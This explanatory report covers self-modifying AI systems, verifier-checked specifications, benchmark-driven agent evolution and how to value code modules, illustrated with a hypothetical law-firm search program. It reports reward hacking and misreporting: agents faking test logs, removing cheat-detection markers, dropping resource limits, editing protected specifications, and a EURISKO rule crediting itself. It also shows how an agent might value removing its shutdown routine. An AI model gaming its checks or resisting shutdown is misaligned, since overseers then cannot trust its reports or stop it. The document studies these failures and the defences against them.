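These are short, self-contained functions. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own system succeeded in 7.79% of attempts on a set of Rust contest problems where the model must also write the specification. The best earlier published figure was 5.51%, for GPT-5.5, under different conditions. A search program with a cache, a changing archive and several users would be even harder to specify and prove correct.

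Some failures still occur in the proof. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a model that wrote a proof in three parts, one for each part of the specification. The proof assistant settled two of those parts automatically, which the model had not anticipated, so the script no longer matched what remained to prove. CLEVER also contains a problem about the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. A few lines of code can generate the sequence, but proving that code correct for every starting number would essentially require settling a famous open conjecture.

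### How often the specification is at fault

Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, and the benchmark's developers accepted all 80. In the first run with Claude, 102 attempts to prove a new specification equivalent to the reference failed, four of them because they ran out of time. Claude attributed 66 of the other failures to the reference alone, nine to its own specification alone and one to both. It classified the remaining 22 as different but defensible readings of the English description. For example, a description that specifies mm-dd-yyyy dates leaves open whether a single-digit month is valid.

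The errors were often small logical mistakes. Fifteen references used "and" where they needed "if … then", as in the last row of the table above, and twelve had missing brackets that changed the meaning. Another 21 were based on a misreading of the task. Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty references, because an agent that can see a faulty specification can often write a program to fit it.

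An earlier check suggested a much lower error rate. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) found defects in roughly 10% of the references in VERINA and CLEVER. They tested specifications on examples, with randomly generated alternative answers, whereas the later auditors tried to prove two specifications equivalent for all inputs. This difference in method probably explains much of the gap.

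Their method takes little effort and can be run before anyone writes the program. For each example, it checks that the input satisfies the precondition, that the expected answer satisfies the postcondition, and that no other answer does. One draft specification was for a program that reports whether a list is a rotated version of a sorted list. Its postcondition required the property to hold if the answer was "true" but placed no condition on "false", so a program that always answered "false" would have passed. The third check caught this error, though it would also reject a sound specification that allows several correct answers, such as search results in any order.

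A verifier can accept nearly all of a set of programs without checking that most of them return the right answer. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method that generates Dafny code. On a standard set of 164 programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. The method's prompt put the expected answers in run-time checks, which Dafny assumes will pass when it verifies the code. The verifier still proved useful properties of these samples, such as that the code stops, but not that it returns the right answer.

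A program can satisfy its postcondition and still be wrong. In another of their examples, the program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be zero or more, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. In their own system, every verified program had a postcondition tied to a separately written specification, yet 11.5% of these programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Faulty specifications are a likely cause, but the tests alone cannot rule out other causes.

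A program that edits itself could derive its specification from its existing code, but that code may be wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They gave three language models English requirements and C programs from programming contests, 500 correct and 903 incorrect, and asked for specifications. GPT-5.5 produced specifications that the verifier could prove for 36.6% of the correct programs when given only the code, and for 25.2% when also given the requirement.

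One case shows why the extra information lowered the score. The task was to count the cells in a diamond that grows by a layer at each step, and the code returned 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the postcondition, which the verifier accepted immediately and would have accepted just as easily if the formula had been wrong. Given the requirement as well, it defined the count layer by layer, which is closer to the task, but the verifier could not prove that this definition agreed with the formula.

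On the incorrect programs, each model wrote a specification faithful to the requirement only about a quarter of the time. When the verifier wrongly accepted a program, the specification had more often copied the program's error than been too weak to catch it (27 cases to 6 for GPT-5.5). The researchers sorted these cases with automated tests, which agreed only moderately with human judgement. If the law firm's index skipped footnotes by mistake, a specification derived from its code might require every later version to skip them too, and the acceptance check would then reject a version that fixed the mistake.

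A system that can edit the specification can pass even more easily by changing it. In early runs of the CLEVER audit, the agent running Kimi K2.5 often changed parts of the file that it was supposed to leave alone. It added assumptions to the theorem it had to prove or rewrote the fixed specification, and some of these edits turned failures into reported successes. Sosso and colleagues then had the surrounding software compare the protected text with the original after each attempt and undo any changes.

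## What do today's self-modifying systems measure, and what goes wrong?

Few tasks have a specification as exact as the one for the index, so most self-modifying systems built since 2023 run each new version on a set of test tasks and favour the versions that score well. Researchers usually freeze the language model and let the system edit the scaffold, the ordinary code that sends requests to the model, gives it tools and processes its answers.

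### An improver that rewrites itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. Its inputs are a piece of code *s*, a function *u* that scores such code, and a language model *L*. The improver asks the model for several better versions of *s* and returns the one with the highest score:

*s′ = I(u, s, L)*

The improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself if somebody supplies a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues used the average score of the code that an improver produces across a set of tasks *D*:

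*û(I) = (1/|D|) × the sum of u(I(u, s, L)) over the tasks (u, s) in D*

In each round, the current improver receives its own source code and this scoring function, and returns the version that runs the next round. The model, the tasks and the scoring functions stay fixed. The paper calls *u* a utility function, but in this report's terms it is a metric.

In the main test, a program had to predict the correct labels of new ten-bit strings from labeled examples, some of which had the wrong label. The correct label depended on whether a hidden subset of the string's bits contained an odd number of ones. With GPT-4, average accuracy rose over the first rounds, as the model rewrote the improver to use known search methods such as genetic algorithms. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, accuracy fell.

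One of the GPT-4 improvers also beat the original on five other tasks without further changes. Its score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on logic puzzles that require a set of true-or-false values to satisfy many conditions, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem. Individual runs didn't improve in every round. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that is better at the test tasks isn't necessarily better at rewriting itself, and they scored only its performance on the tasks.

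### An archive of coding agents

*The Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) presented a system, built by Sakana AI and a laboratory at the University of British Columbia, that replaces the Gödel machine's proof with benchmark tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its variants. In a typical round, it picks a parent from the archive. A language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests a change, and the parent makes that change to its own code. The DGM then runs the benchmark tests on the resulting child.

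Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the rule for choosing parents. An agent's chance is proportional to

*σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)*

where *s* is its score between 0 and 1, *c* is the number of children it already has, and *σ(x)* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). If neither has children, an agent that passes half its tests has about ten times the chance of one that passes a fifth. Once the better agent has ten children, the two chances are nearly equal. As in novelty search, a mediocre variant stays available in case something good can grow from it.

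On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, the DGM's best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that generates several solutions and ranks them. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. The new scaffolds also helped when Sakana AI swapped in a different language model, so the benefits were not specific to one model.

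The DGM favours parents with high benchmark scores, which assumes that high-scoring agents also have good descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on the DGM and on SICA, another self-improving coding agent. The correlation between the score that guided the search and the best result among an agent's descendants was only 0.27 to 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

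Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), scores a whole line of descent, which biologists call a clade. Ideally it would use the expected score of the best agent that the line will contain when the search ends. Since nobody can know that in advance, the system estimates it from the tests so far:

*CMP(a) ≈ S / (S + F)*

CMP stands for clade metaproductivity, and *S* and *F* are the total numbers of tests that agent *a* and its descendants have passed and failed. Suppose agent G passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 3 of 10 each. Agent H passes 4 of 10, and its two children pass 7 of 10 each. G has a higher score than H, but G and its children have passed only 12 of 30 tests (40%), while H and its children have passed 18 of 30 (60%). The HGM chooses parents partly at random, and it would be more likely to choose H.

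This estimate predicted the best descendant much better, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot when predictions based on more tests counted for more. With equal weights, the advantage on SWE-bench was smaller, at 0.51 against 0.44 for SICA. Starting from an agent that solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the HGM reached 56.7% and the DGM 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks, but the HGM used less than half the computing time. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the HGM raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

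Wang and colleagues also prove that knowing the true value of CMP would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions, if proofs required no resources and only the final agent's test score mattered. Because of the second condition, the result gives no assurance about anything the tests don't measure.

### Editing the procedure that proposes edits

The DGM used handwritten code, which it could not change, to turn past failures into instructions for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that does the task and the part that proposes edits in one program and lets the system rewrite both. The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

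On Polyglot, the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly as much as the DGM. The difference was larger outside programming. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the new system's median score rose from 0 to 71%, while the original DGM stayed at 0, as did a version of the new system that could not edit its improvement procedure. However, the starting agent scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the right format. A DGM that people had adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, and its difference from 71% was not statistically significant.

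The hyperagents added features such as persistent memory and a record of how earlier versions performed. Their improvement procedures also produced better agents for grading mathematics, a task they had not trained on. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, mostly edits programs other than itself. A user marks the parts of a program that may change and supplies code that scores each version, and Google's Gemini models propose the edits. Google reported that one resulting rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity. Another result sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it slightly sped up the production of its own successors. Running time is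 very close to what Google wants to improve in a calculation whose answer is easy to check, whereas benchmark scores are a less direct proxy for what developers want from coding agents.

### Scores that rise for the wrong reason

DGM agents sometimes claimed to have used tools they had not used. In one case, an agent wrote a fake log of unit tests passing. Its language model read that log in the next step, so the agent went on as if its code had passed.

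Sakana AI asked the DGM to fix this and wrote a scoring function that relied on special markers in the agent's output to detect invented tool use. Many of the resulting changes addressed the problem, but one variant got a perfect score by removing the markers, which the instructions explicitly forbade. The researchers found this by reading the archive's record of changes, since the cheating wasn't visible in the score. The law firm's search program could do something similar if the firm scored it by the number of failed searches in its log, because deleting the line of code that records failures would bring that number to zero.

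Zelikman and colleagues had a related problem with STOP. They first put the limits on computing time and model calls in the improver's prompt, which was part of the code it could edit. Later versions of the improver dropped the limits and tried to game the score, so the researchers moved the limits into the scoring function.

Keeping the tests out of the system's reach prevents this kind of cheating, but the tests can still be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that the DGM and HGM had used. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or at least about 16% of the benchmark. The rate is probably lower among the other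 problems, because models failed them less often.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This raises scores, whereas flawed tests lower them. Flawed tests also affect which agents a self-modifying system chooses as parents. If a test rejects correct solutions, an agent that happens to meet its unstated requirements scores higher than one that solves the problem another way, and will tend to have more descendants. Concerned that models may have seen the problems before, Wang and colleagues also tried their best agent on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench-Live Lite. It solved 27.0% of the tasks, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader, so at least some of its skill carried over.

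### Whether failures guide the edits

If a system keeps many variants and builds on the best, its best score will still rise when half of all edits help and half do equal harm. A rising best score therefore does not show that the average edit is an improvement.

He looked in the DGM's public logs for a way to tell the difference. For most edits, the DGM picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random and uses it to suggest a change. If that failure guides the edit, the child should solve that task more often than the other tasks its parent failed. Across 145 edits, the children solved 12 of the chosen tasks, compared with the 16.4 expected if the choice made no difference. The success rates were 8.3% for the chosen tasks and 11.6% for the others, a gap that chance could easily explain. An advantage of eight percentage points for the chosen tasks would probably have shown up.

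The edits may still have been useful. The DGM's edits are meant to be general improvements, and one that helped equally with every failed task would show no advantage on this test. But a typical SWE-bench edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. He then simulated the DGM with edits that had no effect on average but varied as much as the real ones. The median best score in the simulation was 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Selection alone could therefore have produced the whole rise, although the simulation cannot establish that it did.

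Self-editing did have one clear advantage in the logs. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when the parent edited itself, compared with 33% when the original agent made every edit. On Polyglot, the figures were 75% and 23%.

He also ran controlled experiments in which a small language model, Qwen3-4B, rewrote its own instructions after seeing one question it had got wrong and the correct answer. This time the failure did guide the edit, as the new instructions fixed that question 52% of the time and the other failed questions 27% of the time. Yet the overall score fell by an average of 19 percentage points, and only 4 of 27 revisions improved it. Much of the damage came from rewriting a line about the length and format of answers, and more lenient marking removed about half the loss. In a second study, where the model could not edit that line, the average loss was one point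 or less.

Performance on new questions improved mainly when many failures had the same cause. In one case, removing a deliberately planted instruction to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten fixed many answers at once. In another, a program that answered questions about a shop's records kept comparing dollars with cents. These experiments used small models and artificial tasks, and the DGM logs come from one system with 2024 models, so stronger editors may do better. Still, an engineer at the law firm who reviews a fix for one failed search should also check how many other searches it breaks.

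### When old scores keep unsafe code running

Suppose that before every search, the search program checks which documents the lawyer may see. To save time, it rewrites itself to store the result and check again only when the lawyer's own permissions change. The rewrite passes every test. Later, the firm allows clients to withdraw access to their files. A withdrawal does not change the lawyer's own permissions, so the program keeps showing files it should hide.

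Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) staged failures like this one in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. Three language models repeatedly rewrote small permission-checking programs to make them run more efficiently, and each version had to pass a full set of tests. After four rounds, the researchers made permission depend on something new, such as a grant held elsewhere in the system. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 now allowed unauthorised actions. Programs optimised by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to reject permitted requests instead, while those optimised by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. All the original programs, which had never stored old answers, also remained correct.

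The researchers then continued all 72 runs, using either old test results or results on updated tests to choose which program the model edited next and which program ran. They varied the results used for each choice separately.

| Program to edit, chosen by | Program to run, chosen by | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old results | Old results | 22 of 72 | 32 of 72 |
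| Updated tests | Old results | 22 of 72 | 32 of 72 |
| Old results | Updated tests | 0 of 72 | 72 of 72 |
| Updated tests | Updated tests | 0 of 72 | 72 of 72 |

Only the check on the running program affected these results. In a separate experiment with the DGM's own code for choosing parents and updating the archive, 22 of 48 runs kept an unsafe program through round 100. Those archives all contained a correct program, but the unsafe one ranked higher on its old score. Choosing from the same archives with updated tests gave a program that was fully correct on those tests in all 48 runs, but further tests with new combinations of events exposed unsafe behaviour in six of these programs.

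An acceptance check can also detect that the current program is failing and still leave it running. Many systems keep the current version when every proposed rewrite fails, which makes sense only if the current version works. In 14 cases, the current program was unsafe and both proposed rewrites failed the tests. Returning to the original program restored safety in all 14. If the original no longer passes either, the system can look for another version that does, or pause.

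Repairs also worked better when the models went back to the original program instead of editing the failed one. Of 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds when the models kept editing the failed code, compared with one when they edited the original, though the difference varied between models. Optimisation still helped with these precautions in place. In the main study, programs under full testing or with a tested fallback ended fully correct, and their running costs fell by more than 43% on average, not counting the tests.

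In the experiments, the systems began each run with a correct program and received updated tests with the new rule. The law firm might not have these advantages. If nobody there realised that client consent affected the search program, rerunning its old tests would not reveal the problem.

### Replacing the evaluator during a search

Even if the rules stay the same, a system can improve beyond what its tests can measure. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators improve along with the agents they score. Iacob and colleagues explain in a blog post that their searches stalled under a fixed evaluation because all the strong candidates eventually looked alike. Some tasks, such as writing a research paper, have no automatic test at all.

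The evaluators in this system are AI reviewers and graders, and the search can rewrite their code too. If they could change at any moment, a higher score might mean only that the evaluator had become more lenient. The system therefore keeps each evaluator fixed between checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it compares the current evaluator with its challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers that it does not use for editing. For paper reviewers, the known answers are past decisions to accept or reject papers. A challenger replaces the current evaluator only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy on the anchor is higher.

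The system then deletes every score that the old evaluator influenced. In a control run that kept those scores, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of agents, much as old scores protected unsafe programs in the permission experiments. Rescoring takes a lot of computation, so the system spaces checkpoints further apart as the search goes on. If each checkpoint comes twice as far into the search as the last, the total number of rescorings is at most about twice the number of original evaluations.

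The results are easiest to interpret where ordinary tests still exist. On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, Iacob and colleagues added an evolving code reviewer to the usual tests. The best agent from this search solved 82.1% of the tasks kept out of the search, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search with fixed evaluators.

For paper writing, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers from the best evolved writer and 21.8% from the writer guided by a fixed evaluator. The reviewers disagreed widely: one accepted 5% of the evolved writer's papers and another accepted 86%. No person reviewed any of the papers, so the higher acceptance rate may not mean that the papers were better. The evidence on mathematical proofs is weaker still. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system built by hand, but the lead disappeared when the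 researchers left their own evolved grader off the grading panel.

An anchor can also fail to reveal a fault in the evaluator. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate for human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by also rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates but agreed with the past decisions less often than the lenient reviewer had. Equal rates are the right target only if the two groups of papers are equally good. The past decisions could not show whether they were, so the researchers had to decide what made a reviewer better.

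The law firm could build an anchor from a few hundred past searches in which lawyers have marked the right documents. The search program could then rewrite its own judge of search results, but a new judge would replace the old one only if it agreed with the lawyers more often. As Iacob and colleagues acknowledge, though, an anchor ties the evaluation to whatever it can already measure. The marked searches, like the thousand stored ones, would include no disk failure, so the new judge could still approve a version without the backup routine.

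## How can an agent represent what a piece of its code is for?

Engineers keep a backup routine because disks fail. An agent that already works with expected utilities could try to store that reason as the amount its expected utility would fall without the routine.

### Subtracting one version from another

This number is the module value of a piece of code. Let *P* be the whole program, *m* a piece of it, and *P[m → r]* the same program with a replacement *r* in place of *m*. Then

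*V(m, r) = EU(P) − EU(P[m → r])*

where *EU* is expected utility and *r* may be nothing at all. On the earlier figures, a year with backups is worth 98 and a year without them 95, so the backup routine has a module value of 3 compared with having no backups.

The value of a piece of code can depend heavily on what would replace it. Suppose that a year is worth 98 with the current index routine, 0 with no index routine, because the program cannot search, 40 with the slow routine that reads every document, and 99 with a newly proposed design. The current routine is then worth 98 compared with nothing, 58 compared with the slow routine and −1 compared with the new design. If the program is deciding whether to adopt the new design, only the −1 matters, and the 98 is no reason to keep the current routine.

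A module's value also depends on what its code leads to. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes the same dependence in plans. If a goal requires actions A, B and C in sequence, A is useless unless B and C follow, so an agent should want to do A only if it predicts that it will also do B and C. Similarly, the firm's second copy of the index is useful only if the program can later restore it. If a rewrite breaks the restore routine, the copying routine only wastes processor time, even though its own code has not changed. If the agent had stored a value of 3 beside the copying routine, that value would now be wrong.

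### What a computation is worth

Researchers have studied a closely related quantity, the value of computation, since the 1960s. It grew out of Ronald Howard's work on the value of information, and in the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how a program could use it to choose a whole sequence of computations. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, define it as the expected improvement in a decision, less the cost of computing. For a single computation with cost *c*:

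*VOC = E[value of the best option afterwards] − value of the best option now − c*

where *E* is the average over the possible results. A computation that cannot change any decision is worth −*c*. If the search program checks its index for damage every night but neither the program nor an engineer ever acts on the report, the check is pure cost. The module value of such a checking routine is roughly the total value of all the computations it will perform.

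Hay and colleagues give an example with three options, which could be three index formats. Format 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and format 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The program already knows the value of format 3. Testing format 1 or format 2 reveals its exact value but subtracts 0.2 from the result. Without testing, the highest expected value is 1. The table shows the expected gain from each test, calculated from these figures.

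| Value of format 3 | Test | Gain if the program must then choose | Gain if it may test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Format 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | Format 2 | −0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1 | Format 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1 | Format 2 | 0.175 | 0.20 |

The program should test format 1 if format 3 is worth 0, and format 2 if format 3 is worth 1. The two tests are the same in both cases, so giving each a fixed rating can't rank them correctly in both. Fixed ratings have the same problem with pieces of code, whose value also depends on the alternatives.

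The −0.20 in the table shows why judging one step at a time can mislead. When format 3 is worth 0, format 2 stays ahead of the other two even if it tests badly, so testing format 2 alone cannot change the choice. But after a bad result the program could test format 1 too, and the two results together might change the choice. Hay and colleagues note that one-step reasoning tends to stop too early for this reason.

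Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, had already called the single-step assumption "untenable in general". Their program for the board game Othello still soundly beat a standard search that evaluated positions in the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions. So a crude estimate of a computation's value can still be useful.

Choosing computations perfectly is usually too hard. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for learning an approximation, which uses the fact that the true value of information lies between the one-step value and the value of perfect information. Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. For example, if knowing exactly what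 a routine is worth would improve the search program's decisions by 50 units, the expected total cost of finding out under the best policy is at most 50 units.

### Code that the program rarely needs

A program can badly misjudge a module's value if it tries to measure it by experiment, as the example of backups shows. Suppose the backup routine reduces utility by 1 unit a day, the disk has a 0.5% chance of failing each day, and having a backup saves 1,000 units when it does. The expected saving is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 units a day, so the routine produces a net gain of 4 units a day.

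The program might run for 30 days with the routine and add up the costs and savings. The chance of 30 days without a failure is 0.995³⁰, or about 86%. In those trials, the routine appears to lose 1 unit a day. In a trial with one failure, it appears to gain about 32 a day. No single trial produces a result near 4, and the results vary so much that the program would need about three and a half years of data to distinguish a gain of 4 a day from no gain with reasonable confidence. The disk in this example is also very unreliable. With the 5% annual risk in the earlier example, 99.6% of 30-day trials would contain no failure.

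A better method is to estimate the parts of the calculation separately. The program can measure how much time the nightly copy takes. It can disconnect the disk on a test machine to see whether the restore works and how much it saves. It can take the chance of failure from published failure rates, as before.

A month without failures is only weak evidence against keeping the backup routine. Suppose the agent thinks the daily chance of failure is equally likely to be 0.5%, which makes the routine worth 4 a day, or 0.05%, which makes it worth −0.5. Its initial estimate of the module value is 1.75. The probability of a month without failures is 86% if the daily chance is 0.5% and 98.5% if it is 0.05%, so the estimate drops only slightly, to 1.60. The agent would need more than 15 consecutive months without failures before it had reason to delete the routine. A program that relied on its first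 trial alone would probably delete it after 30 days.

### Code that overlaps or works together

Suppose the search program has two caches, A and B. Either one is enough to answer repeated searches quickly, which is worth 10 units. Removing A or B alone loses nothing, so each has a module value of 0. But if the program deletes everything with a value of 0 in one rewrite, it deletes both caches and loses 10 units. It can avoid this by deleting one cache and then recalculating, because the remaining cache is then worth 10.

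The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, gives a more intuitive answer. It is a piece's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the pieces. If A comes first, it contributes 10 and B contributes 0. If B comes first, B contributes 10 and A contributes 0. Each cache therefore has a Shapley value of 5, and the two values add up to the total gain.

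That division of credit is fair, but it is a poor basis for deciding what to delete. If running each cache subtracts 1 unit, keeping only one yields 10 − 1 = 9, while keeping both yields 10 − 2 = 8. Yet each cache still has a positive net share of 4, which seems to favour keeping both. The agent therefore has to compare the versions it could become. It cannot compare all of them, since a program with 30 removable pieces has more than a billion possible combinations.

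Redundancy may also be deliberate. Suppose having at least one working cache is worth 10, and each cache is down 10% of the time, independently of the other. One cache is then worth 9 on average, and two are worth 9.9. The second cache adds 0.9, which would justify a running cost of 0.5 but not 1. A test run while both caches work would not show this benefit.

Module values can also add up to more than the modules contribute together. The copying routine costs 1 unit a day and, together with the restore routine, saves an average of 5. If the restore routine costs nothing to keep, the program gains 4 a day with both. Without the restore routine it would lose 1, so that routine has a module value of 5. Without the copying routine it would gain nothing, so the copying routine has a module value of 4. The two module values total 9, although the routines together add only 4.

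An acceptance check that evaluated one edit at a time might never let the program build this pair of routines, or introduce the new index format that needed new code to read it. Yudkowsky describes the same limit in biological evolution, which produces a thousand separate optimisations more easily than two changes that are each harmful alone but beneficial together. Software designers routinely make coordinated changes, and a self-modifying program could do so too if it evaluated related edits together as a single rewrite.

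The value of code also depends on how people use the program. Suppose a cache saves 80 milliseconds on each repeated search but adds 2 milliseconds to every search. On a day with 1,000 searches, 300 of them repeats, it saves 24 seconds and adds 2. If the lawyers start searching mostly by unique case numbers and only 10 of the 1,000 searches are repeats, it saves 0.8 seconds and still adds 2, so the same code now makes searches slower overall.

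Lenat noted that whether a program should store a value or compute it again depends on how often the program uses the value, how often the value changes and how much space it takes. His program EURISKO could therefore attach a caching rule to each kind of information. The rule could be "always", "never" or a test for the program to apply at the time.

### EURISKO's ratings

EURISKO also rated its concepts and rules of thumb on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Lenat distinguished Worth, which was how useful something was in the outside world, from MyWorth, which was how useful EURISKO's own record of it had been to the program. In the war game Traveller, energy guns started at 500 on both ratings. Simulated battles showed that ships with enough armour were immune to energy guns, and their Worth fell to 100. EURISKO had also spent time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons without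 finding much, so it lowered their MyWorth to 400.

A low rating did not show what had gone wrong. After energy guns failed, EURISKO derived the rule that a weapon that cannot hit anything at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was a good rule, but EURISKO had found it by luck, because the main problem with energy guns had been armour.

Credit was even harder to assign when one rule could affect another's rating. H59, one of the first rules EURISKO wrote, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what it was doing so well. He monitored it and found that whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

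Measuring module value would have exposed H59, since EURISKO would have made the same conjectures without it. But that would have required running EURISKO again with the rule removed, and its work on mathematics alone took about 500 hours of computing. Reading names off a list took far less. The comparison would also have been safe only if H59 could not edit the code that performed it. Lenat found this sort of trick hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguards he added. He eventually added a small layer of code that the rules could not modify. The STOP paper later took a similar step by moving its resource limits into the scoring function.

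Another rule was that all machine-made rules were terrible and that EURISKO should eliminate them. This rule was also machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first that EURISKO chose to eliminate.

Even Lenat's account of his own contribution illustrates the difficulty. EURISKO designed a fleet that won a national Traveller tournament in 1981. During the design process, Lenat pruned its rules each morning and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, but added that neither could have won alone. If so, the module value of each was the entire win, and the 60/40 split must come from some other way of dividing credit.

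### Knowing what a part should do

A rating can help a program decide whether to keep a piece of code, but it gives little help with rewriting it. EURISKO was written in Lisp, where the equality test EQ checks whether two values are the same object in memory, while EQUAL also accepts separate lists with the same contents. EURISKO found that EQ was faster and tried it in place of EQUAL in its own code. This occasionally improved the code, but most of the changes introduced bugs because the code needed the broader test.

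Lenat reports that EURISKO succeeded at automatic programming only when it modified functions that he had broken into small, labelled parts. Each label indicated the part's format, purpose and expected running time. A part labelled "ThenDefineNewConcepts", for instance, would be a series of calls in a standard format that created new concepts and should take about ten seconds for each one. With this information, EURISKO could make a meaningful change almost every time, whereas it almost never could when it edited a large, unlabelled block of Lisp.

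Yudkowsky made this kind of understanding central to his early work on "seed AI", meaning an AI designed to understand and improve itself. His 2002 paper describes several levels of understanding:

- An optimising compiler speeds up code without changing the algorithm.
- A more capable program understands simple design purposes. It can see, for example, what a stack stored as a linked list has in common with a stack stored as an array. (A stack is a collection from which a program always removes the newest item first.)
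- A program that can connect an algorithm with some internal measure of usefulness, such as how quickly it retrieves a concept, could invent and test new algorithms.
- At the highest level he describes, the program understands how its source code produces its intelligence as a whole, and can add something new that contributes to it.

In 2002 he thought that the stack example was beyond existing AI, at least if the AI had to work it out for itself. Language models now handle it easily. He also expected that an early self-improving AI would have to work on small parts of itself, with clear metrics that programmers supplied and goals that they probably had to explain. This describes fairly well how people use AlphaEvolve.

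For the search program, a useful record of the backup routine would therefore contain more than its module value.

| Item | Entry for the backup routine |
|---|---|
| Job | Keep a second copy of the index |
| When it matters | The first disk fails |
| What it depends on | The restore routine and a working second disk |
| Estimates | Costs 1 a day; saves 1,000 in a failure; 0.5% chance of failure each day |
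| Compared with | No backups |
| Sources | An engineer's note and published failure rates |

The agent can use this record to recalculate the value when the firm buys a better disk, and to see that the backups need checking after it edits the restore routine. Lenat had a similar reason for recording how EURISKO arrived at a value. The program should rely less on results it had computed under a severe time limit.

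### What the designer meant

The engineer's note in the table describes what a person meant the code to do, while module value measures what the code contributes to the agent's utility. The two often match, but they can differ.

| Code | What its author meant it to do | Effect on the program's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Backup routine | Preserve the index | Positive |
| Workaround for a disk the firm no longer owns | Prevent crashes on that disk | None, or a small cost |
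| Short pause that an engineer left in by accident | Nothing | Positive, if it prevents overloads |
| Shutdown routine | Let engineers stop the program | Negative, if only answered searches count |

The workaround and the pause are harmless cases. A good engineer would delete one and keep the other, whatever their authors intended. The shutdown routine is more serious because the program's objective conflicts with what its designers want the routine to do.

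The Arbital article *Convergent strategies of self-modification* describes an agent that wants only to make paperclips but has a shutdown procedure in its code. If the agent understands its situation well enough, it will not want the procedure to run, because that would mean fewer paperclips. The article calls such code "reflectively inconsistent", since running the code produces a preference against part of itself.

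Suppose the search program's utility function gives it 1 unit for each search it answers. It answers 1,000 a day, and it predicts that the engineers will shut it down for three days next year. The shutdown routine then has a module value of −3,000. The engineers want to keep the routine because they see a 5% chance that the program will start showing confidential files to the wrong people, and they estimate that a shutdown would then prevent 100,000 units of harm. For them, the routine is worth 5,000 − 3,000 = 2,000 units.

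Adding confidentiality to the utility function would not necessarily end the disagreement. If the program estimates a 1% chance of a leak, it will value the routine at 1,000 − 3,000 = −2,000. The value will be positive only if the estimate is above 3%. Whatever fault makes the program leak files might also make it underestimate the risk. The engineers most need the shutdown routine when the program's calculations are wrong, so they can't safely make keeping the routine depend on those calculations.

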